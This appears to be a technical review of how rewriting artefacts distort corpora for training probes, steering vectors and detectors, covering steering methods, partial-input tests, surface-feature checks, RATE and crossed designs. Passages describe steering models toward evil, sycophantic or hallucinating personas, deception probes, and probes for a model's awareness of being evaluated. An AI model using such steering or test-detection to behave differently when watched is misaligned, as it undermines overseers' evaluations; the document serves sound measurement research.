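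Judges given the steered conversations picked the speaker with the higher requested level 74% to 80% of the time, but rated the naturalness of the dialogue at only 2.6 to 21.6 out of 100. Human raters agreed that steering made the traits visible and the dialogue unnatural. As with prompted rewrites, steering preserved the order of the levels better than the exact amounts.

Instead of using a steering vector, FATE-5 trains a small network to turn the five requested numbers into a learned prompt, then adjusts the model for naturalness. Its questionnaire errors were 8.9 to 12.4 points. The network was trained partly on other personality questionnaires, which probably explains part of this lead. In conversations, its traits were about as easy to identify as those from steering, but the dialogue was more natural.

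Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used degrees differently. They found that an instruction such as one to be sycophantic changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method changes the activation a at each token to

a + α · max(0, w · a + c) · z

The vector z, the weights w and the constant c are learned. During training, α is a judge's score for how strongly the reply shows the trait, so a mild example requires a smaller change than a strong one. When the model is used, α sets the overall strength of the change.

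The table gives trait scores out of 100, averaged over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The researchers adjusted the strength of each method until the text had a coherence score of 80. All three methods intervene at one layer.

| Model | Difference of means | Learned vector, same strength everywhere | Learned vector, strength varies by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
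| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.3 |

On the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from learning the vector instead of subtracting means, and varying the strength by token added another 10 to 12 points. On Qwen, only varying the strength helped. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the judge's graded scores.

### Contrasting prompts or replies

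Heyman and Vandeputte trained their vectors to reproduce a prompt's effect on a fixed reply. They ran the same reply through the model twice, once after the ordinary question and once with an added instruction, and took the difference between the activations. Because the reply doesn't change, its length and punctuation can't directly contribute to that difference. The difference can still reflect the presence of the instruction, and Kumar's deception probes responded to an instruction even when the model failed to follow it.

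Contrasting two different replies to the same question has the opposite weakness. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli et al., 2026) compared this method with a more controlled one in models that answer questions about images. The researchers wanted a vector that would encourage a model, for example, to ask which man is meant or answer for each when someone asks what the man is holding and the picture shows several men.

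In their *free-form* method, they appended either a suitable reply or one that arbitrarily picked a man, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. In the *multiple-choice* method, both replies appeared in the prompt as options, and the two sequences differed only in the final letter, A or B. The letter itself cancels out if the suitable reply is option A as often as option B.

The multiple-choice vectors were more consistently effective than the free-form vectors across three models and two datasets, even though the steered models had to write full sentences. However, Riedler and colleagues used multiple-choice vectors to select the layers for both methods, which may have disadvantaged the free-form vectors.

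They also checked whether the direction had picked up the difference between A and B, an obvious possible artefact. At the layers they steered, it separated A from B no better than chance, while separating suitable from unsuitable replies with at least 99.2% accuracy.

A graded corpus would fit this format easily, with two versions of a document as the options. Both sequences would contain the rewriter's style, so it would no longer distinguish them directly. But the format doesn't remove a regular difference between the options. If the more flattering option is always longer, the activation at its letter could still represent the choice of the longer reply.

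### A vector that carried a label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, described a vector whose effect seems to have come almost entirely from an artefact. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement followed from another ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). The model almost always answered "entailment", so it was nearly perfect on some logical rules and always wrong on others.

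To correct this, they subtracted the mean activation over 100 failures from the mean over 100 successes. Both groups contained only contradiction questions, but every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", which biased the vector towards one label.

Accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers applied the vector only to contradiction questions. When they applied it to 500 questions from the rules that the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly labelled 298 questions as contradictions. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, lowered accuracy to 44.2%, so the problem wasn't specific to subtracting means.

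Two further tests support this explanation. Increasing the model's score for the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other benchmarks. The vector worked when added only at the final label, but had no effect when added only while the model was reasoning.

The results at lower strengths are harder to interpret. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradiction questions without harming the others. Yet their figures show accuracy on the original benchmark rising from 69.6% to 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1, then falling to 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. The 69.6% is the model's accuracy on both kinds of question together. If the later figures also cover both kinds, the same vector at a lower strength did fix the contradiction questions without harming the others.

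The paper names three possible corrections:

- balancing the successes and failures so that each label is equally common in both groups
- removing the part of the vector that lies along the difference between the labels
- swapping the labels in some examples so that the logic, rather than the word, distinguishes the groups

It reports no results for any of them, so it is still unclear how well they work. The researchers also did not measure the cosine between the vector and the label direction, which would have shown how much of the vector the second correction would remove.

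This experiment used two classes and no rewriting, but graded rewrites can contain a similar cue. If most level 4 replies open with "What a magnificent letter!", part of the vector may just make "magnificent" more likely as an early word. Using the same source document at every level doesn't prevent this, just as using only contradiction questions didn't remove the label.

### Reliability across examples and prompts

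A steering vector with the right average effect can still have the opposite effect on individual questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. They measured whether steering raised the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. It lowered that preference on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

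Researchers made seven steering vectors for each behaviour, each from a different prompt format. Some prompts already included the answer, some included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some included five examples. Every format worked on average, and none was clearly best. But the cosine similarities between vectors built from the same questions in different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

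Small samples don't explain these differences. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated samples in one format had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. More data therefore gave a precise estimate of a vector that still depended on the format.

Under this decomposition, if two vectors each have a cosine of c with the behaviour direction and their artefact parts are orthogonal, the cosine between the vectors is c². The vector in the opening example has a cosine of 0.45 with the behaviour direction, so two such vectors, built with rewriters whose styles were unrelated, would have a cosine of 0.45² ≈ 0.2 with each other. A high cosine is less conclusive, since both rewriters may add the same long words and commas.

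Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the differences between individual positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the vector. They measured separation as the gap between the groups' means relative to the spread within the groups. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis using the same data and model, Braun (2025) argues that one fixed direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

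Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no link between how well the training examples separated and how well steering worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including sycophancy, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the resulting text. The correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive link but not a modest one.

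The two studies may have measured different things. Bas and Novak describe separation as a difference between mean activations in one place and between trait scores in another, and neither difference accounts for spread. Two groups whose means are 4 apart with a standard deviation of 4 overlap heavily, while groups whose means are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 0.5 hardly overlap. The first pair has the larger raw gap, but the second scores higher on the measure used by Braun and colleagues.

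Braun and colleagues defined success as the change from the unsteered model in a choice between two answers, while Bas and Novak used the final trait score in free text. That score can be high because the model already showed the behaviour, or low because strong steering ruined the text. As Bas and Novak increased steering strength, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

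The image-question study by Riedler and colleagues suggests that a direction can separate two kinds of reply and still do little on its own to change free text. Their directions separated the replies almost perfectly, yet in one dataset steering alone made Qwen3-VL ask for clarification in only 3% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 44% for a prompt and 92% for the prompt and vector together. A small change in preference between two fixed answers may not be enough to make a model write something different.

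Separation is an even less reliable guide in a corpus with artefacts, because an artefact can itself produce separation. In the opening example, the groups are 2 standard deviations apart in behaviour alone, but the style increases this to about 4.5 along v without adding any behaviour to the vector.

### Different vectors with similar effects

If vectors with very different directions work about equally well, the effect can't reveal which direction the model itself uses for the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument formally. For small changes, adding αv to the activations changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each output is to each activation. If there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

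J(v + v₀) = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore have the same effect, although they point in different directions. Adding any other multiple of v₀ to v also leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The proof depends on a direction, v₀, that does not affect the output. But J varies with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another. Two vectors are interchangeable in general only if v₀ has no effect for any prompt, which is a much stronger condition.

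Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on two models and five traits, including politeness and sentiment. Adding random directions at right angles to a steering vector usually barely changed the trait scores. This is weak evidence for the general claim, since a random direction among thousands is unlikely to be closely related to politeness.

They compared vectors extracted by difference of means with vectors extracted by principal component analysis. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the vectors' effects on the trait scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The lowest cosine came from Llama's sentiment vectors, which pointed in partly opposite directions. Similar scores could mean that both vectors changed sentiment equally or that neither changed it much, and comparing them only with each other can't distinguish these cases.

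If a steering vector built from graded rewrites contains an artefact along a direction that hardly affects the output, the artefact does little harm in steering, although it could still mislead a probe. Other artefacts do change the output, and a classifier that measures only flattery may not detect them. For example, two vectors can have equal flattery scores while one of them makes every reply twice as long.

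## Which checks can be run on the corpus before training?

A researcher can find many artefacts in the corpus before training a probe or computing a steering vector. Most checks need only word counts and a simple classifier. Four have published precedents, namely tests on part of the input, tests on surface features, lists of give-away words and blind human ratings. Those precedents mostly used data with two or three classes. Two other checks, plotting each feature against the level and rewriting a document to the level it already has, follow from the earlier argument about steps and slopes.

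### Tests on part of the input

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. The label depends on how the sentences relate, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should be correct about a third of the time. If it does better, the hypotheses contain clues to the label.

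Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, ran this test on data written by language models. They gave three models the instructions used for SNLI, a collection in which crowd workers wrote hypotheses for image captions. They trained one classifier based on BERT, a small language model, and another that only counts words. The last column shows how often the classifiers agreed with the labels in a sample of 300 pairs.

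| Writer of the hypotheses | BERT, hypothesis only | Word counts, hypothesis only | Labels confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% | 64% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 80% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 85% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% | 94.3% |

The models left stronger clues than people did. One likely reason is that many people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each of the other sets. A rewrite corpus also usually has a single author.

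*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), the extended study, shows how simple the clues were. Using only ten words, a classifier labelled more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly but barely beat guessing on the human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses contain "swimming" 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than a fifth of its contradictions, presumably because few people in the captions were swimming. Some words that gave away the label, such as "Someone" in Llama's neutral hypotheses, came from the examples in the prompt.

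The procedure has four steps, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out. The researcher chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to it, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced examples, and tests it on the reduced test set. In a graded corpus, the part should be one that carries no information about the level by itself:

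- For relevance, it could be the passage without the query. With four equally common levels, as in SyCL, the classifier should get 25% right.
- For flattery, it could be the advice without the praise. In the bakery set, this would expose the change from "Cut" to "you might cut".
- For any behaviour, it could be the source document. If every source has all five versions, the result is exactly 20%. If the classifier beats the share of the most common level, rejections have probably left some topics short of some levels.

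A simple classifier trained on the corpus suits this test better than a large language model that already knows a lot. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three language models answer without seeing the question and takes a majority vote. But according to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), reasoning models can choose correctly without the question and without relying on shallow cues.

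Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found something similar with biomedical yes/no questions. Without the evidence passages, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using information learned in earlier training.

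### What the result can and cannot prove

A high score on part of the input doesn't prove that a model trained on the whole input relies on the same clue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with SNLI examples that simple models had labelled correctly, many of them from the hypothesis alone. They edited each premise so that a different label became correct. A model that ignored the premise would have kept the old label, but a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in 42% of cases.

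In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets and found, less reassuringly, that models' reliance on such clues depends on the task and the data.

Srikanth and Rudinger's result also may not carry over to graded corpora. Reading the premise raised accuracy on SNLI from 70% to 91%, so training strongly favoured using it. In the earlier example with behaviour and style, the behaviour added only one percentage point, so a model trained on such a corpus would lose very little accuracy by ignoring it.

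A score near chance doesn't prove that the corpus is clean either. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the two together predicted the label. For example, the code word B in the hypothesis meant entailment if the premise contained A, but contradiction if it contained C. A classifier given only one of the sentences couldn't use the code words, but a model given both could get every example right.

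Real data contains weaker versions of this. When Feng and colleagues also gave a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. That noun looks useless to a person, but with it the classifier solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

### Tests on surface features

Another test reduces the whole text to features such as length and punctuation. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used 27 of them, including word length, sentence length, and the rates of digits, capitals and line breaks. They trained a logistic regression on these features to separate human-written from machine-written scientific text in ten collections. Its macro-F1 was between 0.833 and 0.997, even though the features don't record which words a text contains.

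They then scored each feature separately to find the source of the signal. In three collections of paper abstracts, four formatting features were enough for an AUROC of at least 0.943. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine-written ones were unbroken blocks. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine-written ones.

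This trace came from how people collected the text, not from a language model's style. Level 0 texts taken straight from web pages could contain a similar trace.

For a graded corpus, the researcher would train the classifier to predict the level, keeping all versions of a source on the same side of the train-test split. It makes sense to include function words such as "the", "not" and "but" in the classifier's input, because they can carry strong clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had language models write some inference examples in the style of an older collection, and others under instructions that ruled out its best-known clues. With nouns removed, the old-style examples were easier than the others for all eight language models they tested. With only nouns and verbs left, the old-style examples were harder for all seven models given that version, so many of the clues must have been in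 the words removed.

The researcher should also repeat the test on differences between versions of the same source. Suppose source lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 words, and each level adds exactly 7 words. Length then separates levels 0 and 4 with an AUROC of only about 0.65, because some sources are much longer than others. But the level 4 version of each source is always 28 words longer than the level 0 version. Length is therefore a perfect clue for a reward model trained on such pairs, though only a weak one for a classifier that reads one text at a time.

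A high score shows that surface features predict the level. As Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out for their own test, this is evidence about the data, not about any detector trained on it. It also doesn't show that the features are artefacts, since exclamation marks, for example, may be a legitimate part of enthusiastic flattery. A low score is evidence only about the listed features and the kinds of pattern the classifier can learn.

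### Telling a step from a slope

The next check is to plot each feature's average at each level, because a single score can't show where along the scale a feature changes. The numbers below are invented averages for a corpus of 2,000 replies rewritten at four levels of flattery. The second column of numbers comes from a fifth request, which asked the rewriter for level 0 even though the source was already at level 0.

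| Feature | Source, untouched | Source rewritten at level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 120 | 104 | 110 | 118 | 127 | 136 |
| Commas per 100 words | 4.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 words | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Pieces of advice | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The comma row is the easiest to read. It steps up from 4.0 in the source to 6.6 at level 1 and then stays about the same. If rewritten text replaces the source as level 0, the row becomes nearly constant, and commas no longer distinguish level 0 from the other levels.

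The word counts are more misleading. Replies at level 4 are only 16 words longer than the untouched source, but the rewriter cuts 16 words from whatever it receives and then adds about 8 per level, so level 4 is 32 words longer than the rewritten level 0. Replacing the source with the rewritten level 0 would therefore fix the commas but make the length artefact worse.

The number of exclamation marks changes steadily with the level, and replacing the source does not remove this trend. The amount of advice stays almost constant up to level 2 and then falls. If the definition says that praise displaces advice at level 4, the drop to 1.3 is intended, but the drop at level 3 is an off-target change. A straight line fitted to the advice row would hide the difference between these two drops.

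Averages can also hide opposite changes in different kinds of source, such as GPT-5.4's changes to contractions in van Nuenen's stories. Plotting each kind of source separately would show these changes.

The size of a difference matters more here than its statistical significance, because with 2,000 sources even trivial differences will be significant. If the length difference between two levels averages 1 word with a standard deviation of 20, its standard error is 20/√2000, or about 0.45, so the average is more than two standard errors from zero. Yet choosing the longer text would identify the higher level in only about 52% of pairs.

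### Rewriting a document to the level it already has

The same-level rewrite in the table is also a check in its own right. The researcher takes a document at a known level, requests that level with the prompt used for the corpus, and compares the result with the original. If the behaviour really stayed the same, everything else that changed is an off-target change. (Rewriting a text twice is a related method, but its main use is in testing trained models.)

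The comparison should cover content as well as style. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes suitable measures for 91,953 pairs of original and rewritten abstracts. They include similarity in meaning and the shares of the original's numerals and capitalised terms that reappear in the rewrite.

If a language model measures the texts, the researcher also needs to know how much its answers vary when a text hasn't changed. For *SlopShape* (2026), models reworded their own blog posts. In a check of 20 posts, 16.0% of the answers about their features changed after rewording, but 10.9% changed when the same text was scored twice, so the rewording accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

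It helps to measure how much rewriting changes both an untouched source and an existing rewrite. The first measurement estimates the size of the step at level 0. The second shows whether traces of rewriting keep building up with each pass, which is the danger in stepwise rewriting like that of Bohacek and colleagues. In *ARB* (2026), rewrites of human texts had 79.8% as many words as the originals, with a normalised edit distance of 0.602 (0 means no change). When models rewrote text they had generated themselves, the figures were 88.7% and 0.348.

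Comparison with a plain rewriting prompt can help show what caused a change. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists several prompts meant to capture neutral rewriting, but most include a specific aim, such as clarity or formality. The closest to neutral is "Rephrase the following text". If replies become warmer under the level 0 prompt but not under this one, the level 0 prompt's mention of flattery is probably the cause.

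Same-level rewriting at level 0 can't show whether artefacts change with the requested level, because that level stays fixed. It can also give false reassurance if the rewriter copies the document, as Chang and colleagues' model sometimes did. If the level of flattery drifts during the rewrite, some of the measured change comes from that drift rather than the rewriting, so someone has to check the rewritten document's level.

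### Words that predict one level

Proebsting and Poliak counted a word as a give-away if at least 80% of the hypotheses containing it had the same label, and sorted these words by frequency. A fixed cut-off is easy to apply but misses common words with a slight preference for one label. Gardner and colleagues instead used a statistic that takes frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

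Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. With five equally common levels, p₀ is 0.2. In a graded corpus, counting a word only once per text is better, because a reply with "magnificent" in every sentence would otherwise inflate n.

If "magnificent" appears in 100 texts, 60 of them at level 4, its z is 0.4/0.04 = 10. If "your" appears in 8,000 texts, only 1,840 of them (23%) at level 4, its z is still about 6.7. With 10,000 words and five levels, there are 50,000 tests, and the strict Bonferroni correction puts the threshold for 1% significance at about 5.1. Both words exceed that threshold, though neither comes close to the 80% cut-off.

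The statistic is still approximate because it treats texts as independent, even though versions of the same source are not. A topic word like "bakery" that remains in all five versions will correctly have a z of about 0.

*CKBP v2* (2023) applied the test to a collection of common-sense statements labelled plausible or implausible. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, which the researchers concluded were too infrequent to matter much. Gardner and colleagues found evidence in SNLI that flagged words do affect models. They gave a trained model single words with no context and compared those with the highest and lowest z for each label. The high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-scoring words did, although single words are a very unnatural input.

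The researcher then has to read the list. "Magnificent" is part of the flattery, but "your" is harder to justify, and any word copied from the prompt is suspect. The list misses clues that depend on word order or combinations of words, so it is worth counting short phrases and opening sentences too.

### Blind human ratings

People need to rate a sample of the texts to test whether they show the levels requested, which none of the checks so far does. The raters see the texts in random order, without the requested levels, and use the definitions from the rewriting prompt. The main result is the share of texts requested at each level that raters assign to that level. Raters can also compare two versions of one source at neighbouring levels and judge which shows more of the behaviour, which tests whether the levels are in the right order.

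Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had 14 volunteers label their new inference examples blind. The volunteers agreed with the intended label on 85.6% of the items written by language models. Most items had only one rater, so a disagreement could mean that either the item or the rater was wrong. On the 32 items with several raters, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A graded corpus also needs several raters on some items, because low agreement between them suggests that the definitions are vague, however well the rewriter followed them.

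The necessary sample depends on how narrow the interval has to be. If raters confirm a share p of n texts, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

Estimating a share of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes 62 texts, and estimating it to within 5 points takes 246. Each level needs its own sample, so a corpus with five levels needs about 310 or 1,230 ratings. Around 60 texts per level would be enough to discover that a level has largely failed, but not to distinguish 80% from 85%.

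A high overall agreement rate can hide a level where agreement is low. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 89.7% of Llama's labels, but with only 73% of the 100 entailments they checked (confidence interval about 64% to 82%). They also excluded a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they required at least 80% agreement and agreed with only 77% of its 300 labels. Assuming the pairs are independent, the confidence interval for that figure is 72% to 82%, so a second sample could have put PaLM 2 above the threshold.

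The formula fails when raters confirm every text, because it then gives an interval of zero width. In that case, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, so 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of about 15%.

When raters order pairs of documents from neighbouring levels, 50% correct means they can't tell the levels apart. If they order 60 of 100 pairs correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 50.4% to 69.6%, which only just excludes 50%. A researcher who gets this result for levels 3 and 4 could have more pairs rated or merge the two levels.

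Good ratings don't rule out artefacts. Raters read texts one at a time, but Feng and colleagues argue that artefacts become visible only across the whole dataset. Of the datasets Proebsting and Poliak checked, GPT-4's natural language inference data had the highest share of confirmed labels, but it was also the easiest to classify without reading the premise.

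## Which checks can be run on the trained model?

Finding an artefact in the corpus doesn't prove that the trained model relies on it, as the SNLI results showed. To find out what a model responds to, researchers change one property of a text and measure how much the model's score changes. They usually have a language model rewrite the text, which may alter other properties too, so they need a way to separate the effect of the intended change from the effects of any others.

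### Rewriting a text twice

Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to measure what reward models respond to. It could equally test a flattery detector, or any other model that gives a text y a score R(y). Each text either has the attribute under study (W = 1) or lacks it (W = 0). The goal is to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the average change in score if W went from 0 to 1 and everything else in the text stayed the same:

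ATE = E[ R(y with W = 1) − R(y with W = 0) ]

The naive estimate is the average score of texts with the attribute minus the average score of texts without it. If the flattering replies in the test set are also long, this difference includes the effect of length as well as that of flattery.

The other two estimates use rewrites and average a difference over all the texts. In the table, Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that adds the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is one that removes it.

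| Estimate | Text without the attribute | Text with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) |

The single-rewrite estimate compares a text with its rewrite, so topic can't affect it, but only one of the two versions has been through the rewriter. RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so both versions have been through the rewriter.

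For example, suppose a detector's score rises by 1 for each level of flattery, and a plain source at level 0 scores 1. The true effect of going from level 0 to level 4 is then 4.

| Effect of off-target changes on the score | Source | Rewritten at level 4 | Rewritten back to level 0 | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| +2 in every rewrite | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
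| +2 at level 4 only | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| +1 for each pass | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In the second row, the rewriter tidies the text at every requested level, so the effect of the tidying cancels out. In the third row, it lengthens the text when asked to add flattery and shortens it when asked to remove flattery. Both estimates are 6, which is wrong because they include the effect of length as well as the effect of flattery.

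In the last row, the trace builds up with each pass. RATE's estimate is too low here because the level 0 text has been rewritten twice and the level 4 text only once. If the source had been at level 4, the estimate would have been 5, so the errors would cancel in a test set with equal numbers of plain and flattering sources. But graded corpora usually start from plain documents, so it is better to compare the level 4 rewrite with a same-level rewrite of the source, since each has had one pass. In the example, the same-level rewrite would score 2, giving the correct difference of 4.

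### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues divide everything about a text apart from W into attributes that the rewriter never changes, such as topic (Z), and attributes that it may change, such as grammar (ξ). They then make two assumptions:

- The new values of ξ come from the same distribution whichever way the rewriter is changing W.
- The score is a sum of two parts, R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so the effect of W doesn't depend on ξ.

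If ξ′ and ξ″ are the values in the two rewrites, the double-rewrite difference is

[ R₁(1, Z) + R₂(ξ′) ] − [ R₁(0, Z) + R₂(ξ″) ]

R₂(ξ′) and R₂(ξ″) are equal on average, so they cancel and leave R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z), the effect of the attribute. Under the paper's theorem, the estimate is unbiased and √n-consistent if scores are bounded and the texts are an independent sample containing both values of W. Its typical error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many texts. The theorem shows that the method can work, but Reber and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees in advance that a rewriter will meet the conditions.

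The second assumption may be as doubtful as the first for a detector trained on graded rewrites. All the strong flattery in its training data was in the rewriter's tidy prose, so the detector may have learned to respond to praise only in that style. RATE also compares rewritten texts with each other, so it would find a strong response to flattery even if the detector barely reacted to the same compliments in a hastily typed message.

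### How RATE performed

In the main test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The true effect of the first letter on a reward model's score should be close to zero. As they misspelled more of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, using 11 versions of a set of film reviews. The share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% in the first version to 100% in the last, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. Across versions, the naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly changed. In a third test, they varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 answers, and RATE's estimate was again the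 most stable.

Reber and colleagues suggest this kind of stability as a check that the rewriter's errors cancel, but it would not reveal an artefact that rises with the level of the behaviour. A rewriter that adds words whenever the prompt requests flattery will do so whatever the source text, so the error would be about the same in every version of the test set and the estimate would look stable.

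The choice of method can change the conclusion considerably. For eight randomly chosen forum answers, the paper lists the reward model's scores for the original, the rewrite and the second rewrite. These scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17. The single-rewrite method estimates that longer answers score 0.019 higher on average, while RATE estimates 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to settle the matter, but on the full datasets the naive method also found much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One reward model, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, had improved less than the naive estimates suggested.

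The method is cheap (rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60), but some texts have no sensible counterpart. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative, it ended up asking whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Scores for texts like this are of little use for judging a detector.

### Measuring style separately

Another check is to measure the rewriter's style separately and test whether the trained model's scores correlate with it. Habibullah and colleagues trained a classifier on short sequences of text to distinguish language model rewrites of maths problems from their human-written sources. On unfamiliar problems, it had an AUROC of 0.880. It also recognised the benchmark's correct documents with an AUROC of 0.804, although Gemini wrote those and the classifier had not been trained on any text from Google's models.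 It separated the correct documents from the near-misses with an AUROC of 0.750, so a retriever could score higher on this benchmark just by ranking documents in that style higher.

For each query, they then calculated the correlation between each retriever's document scores and the documents' style scores. Scores from the original model and the one trained on computer-verified edits didn't track style. The recipe model, trained on rewrites made with the benchmark's own prompt, had an average correlation of 0.171 and exceeded the verified model's correlation on 94.2% of queries.

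The reference model, trained on rewrites from an unrelated prompt, showed only a trace of the habit, but it closed about 30 points of the 45-point gap between the verified and recipe models on the easy tier. A preference for the style that the classifier measures therefore can't explain much of those 30 points, though the classifier may miss some of what distinguishes rewritten text. This makes it more plausible that the reference model had learned to match thoroughly reworded problems.

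Style also did not explain the recipe model's successes on the hard tier, where only that model found the right document for 1,401 queries. The style score of the correct document distinguished these queries from the others with an AUROC of only 0.511. Word overlap with the query was a somewhat better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.639.

To adapt this check to flattery, a researcher should train the style classifier on plain sources and rewrites of them at the same level of flattery. If the rewrites were more flattering than the sources, the classifier would learn flattery along with style. The researcher should also calculate the correlation among texts that human raters put at the same level. Otherwise, the flattery detector's scores could correlate with style only because both rise with the level of flattery.

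### Crossing the behaviour with another feature

A correlation with style doesn't prove that style causes the scores. A crossed design comes closer, because it varies the behaviour and the suspected artefact separately. Suppose a detector gives these average scores to four groups of replies:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Flattery adds 0.3 whether the reply is short or long, and greater length adds 0.4 whether the reply is plain or flattering. If all the plain replies in a corpus were short and all the flattering ones were long, the corpus would contain only the 0.1 and 0.8 groups, and the whole difference of 0.7 would appear to come from flattery.

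*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied this design to probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova added a group of real user requests that DeepSeek-V3 had turned into benchmark-style questions, such as multiple-choice questions with four options. A second added group contained the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark.

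The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary requests of matched length, and the paired probe learned from all four groups.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
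| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

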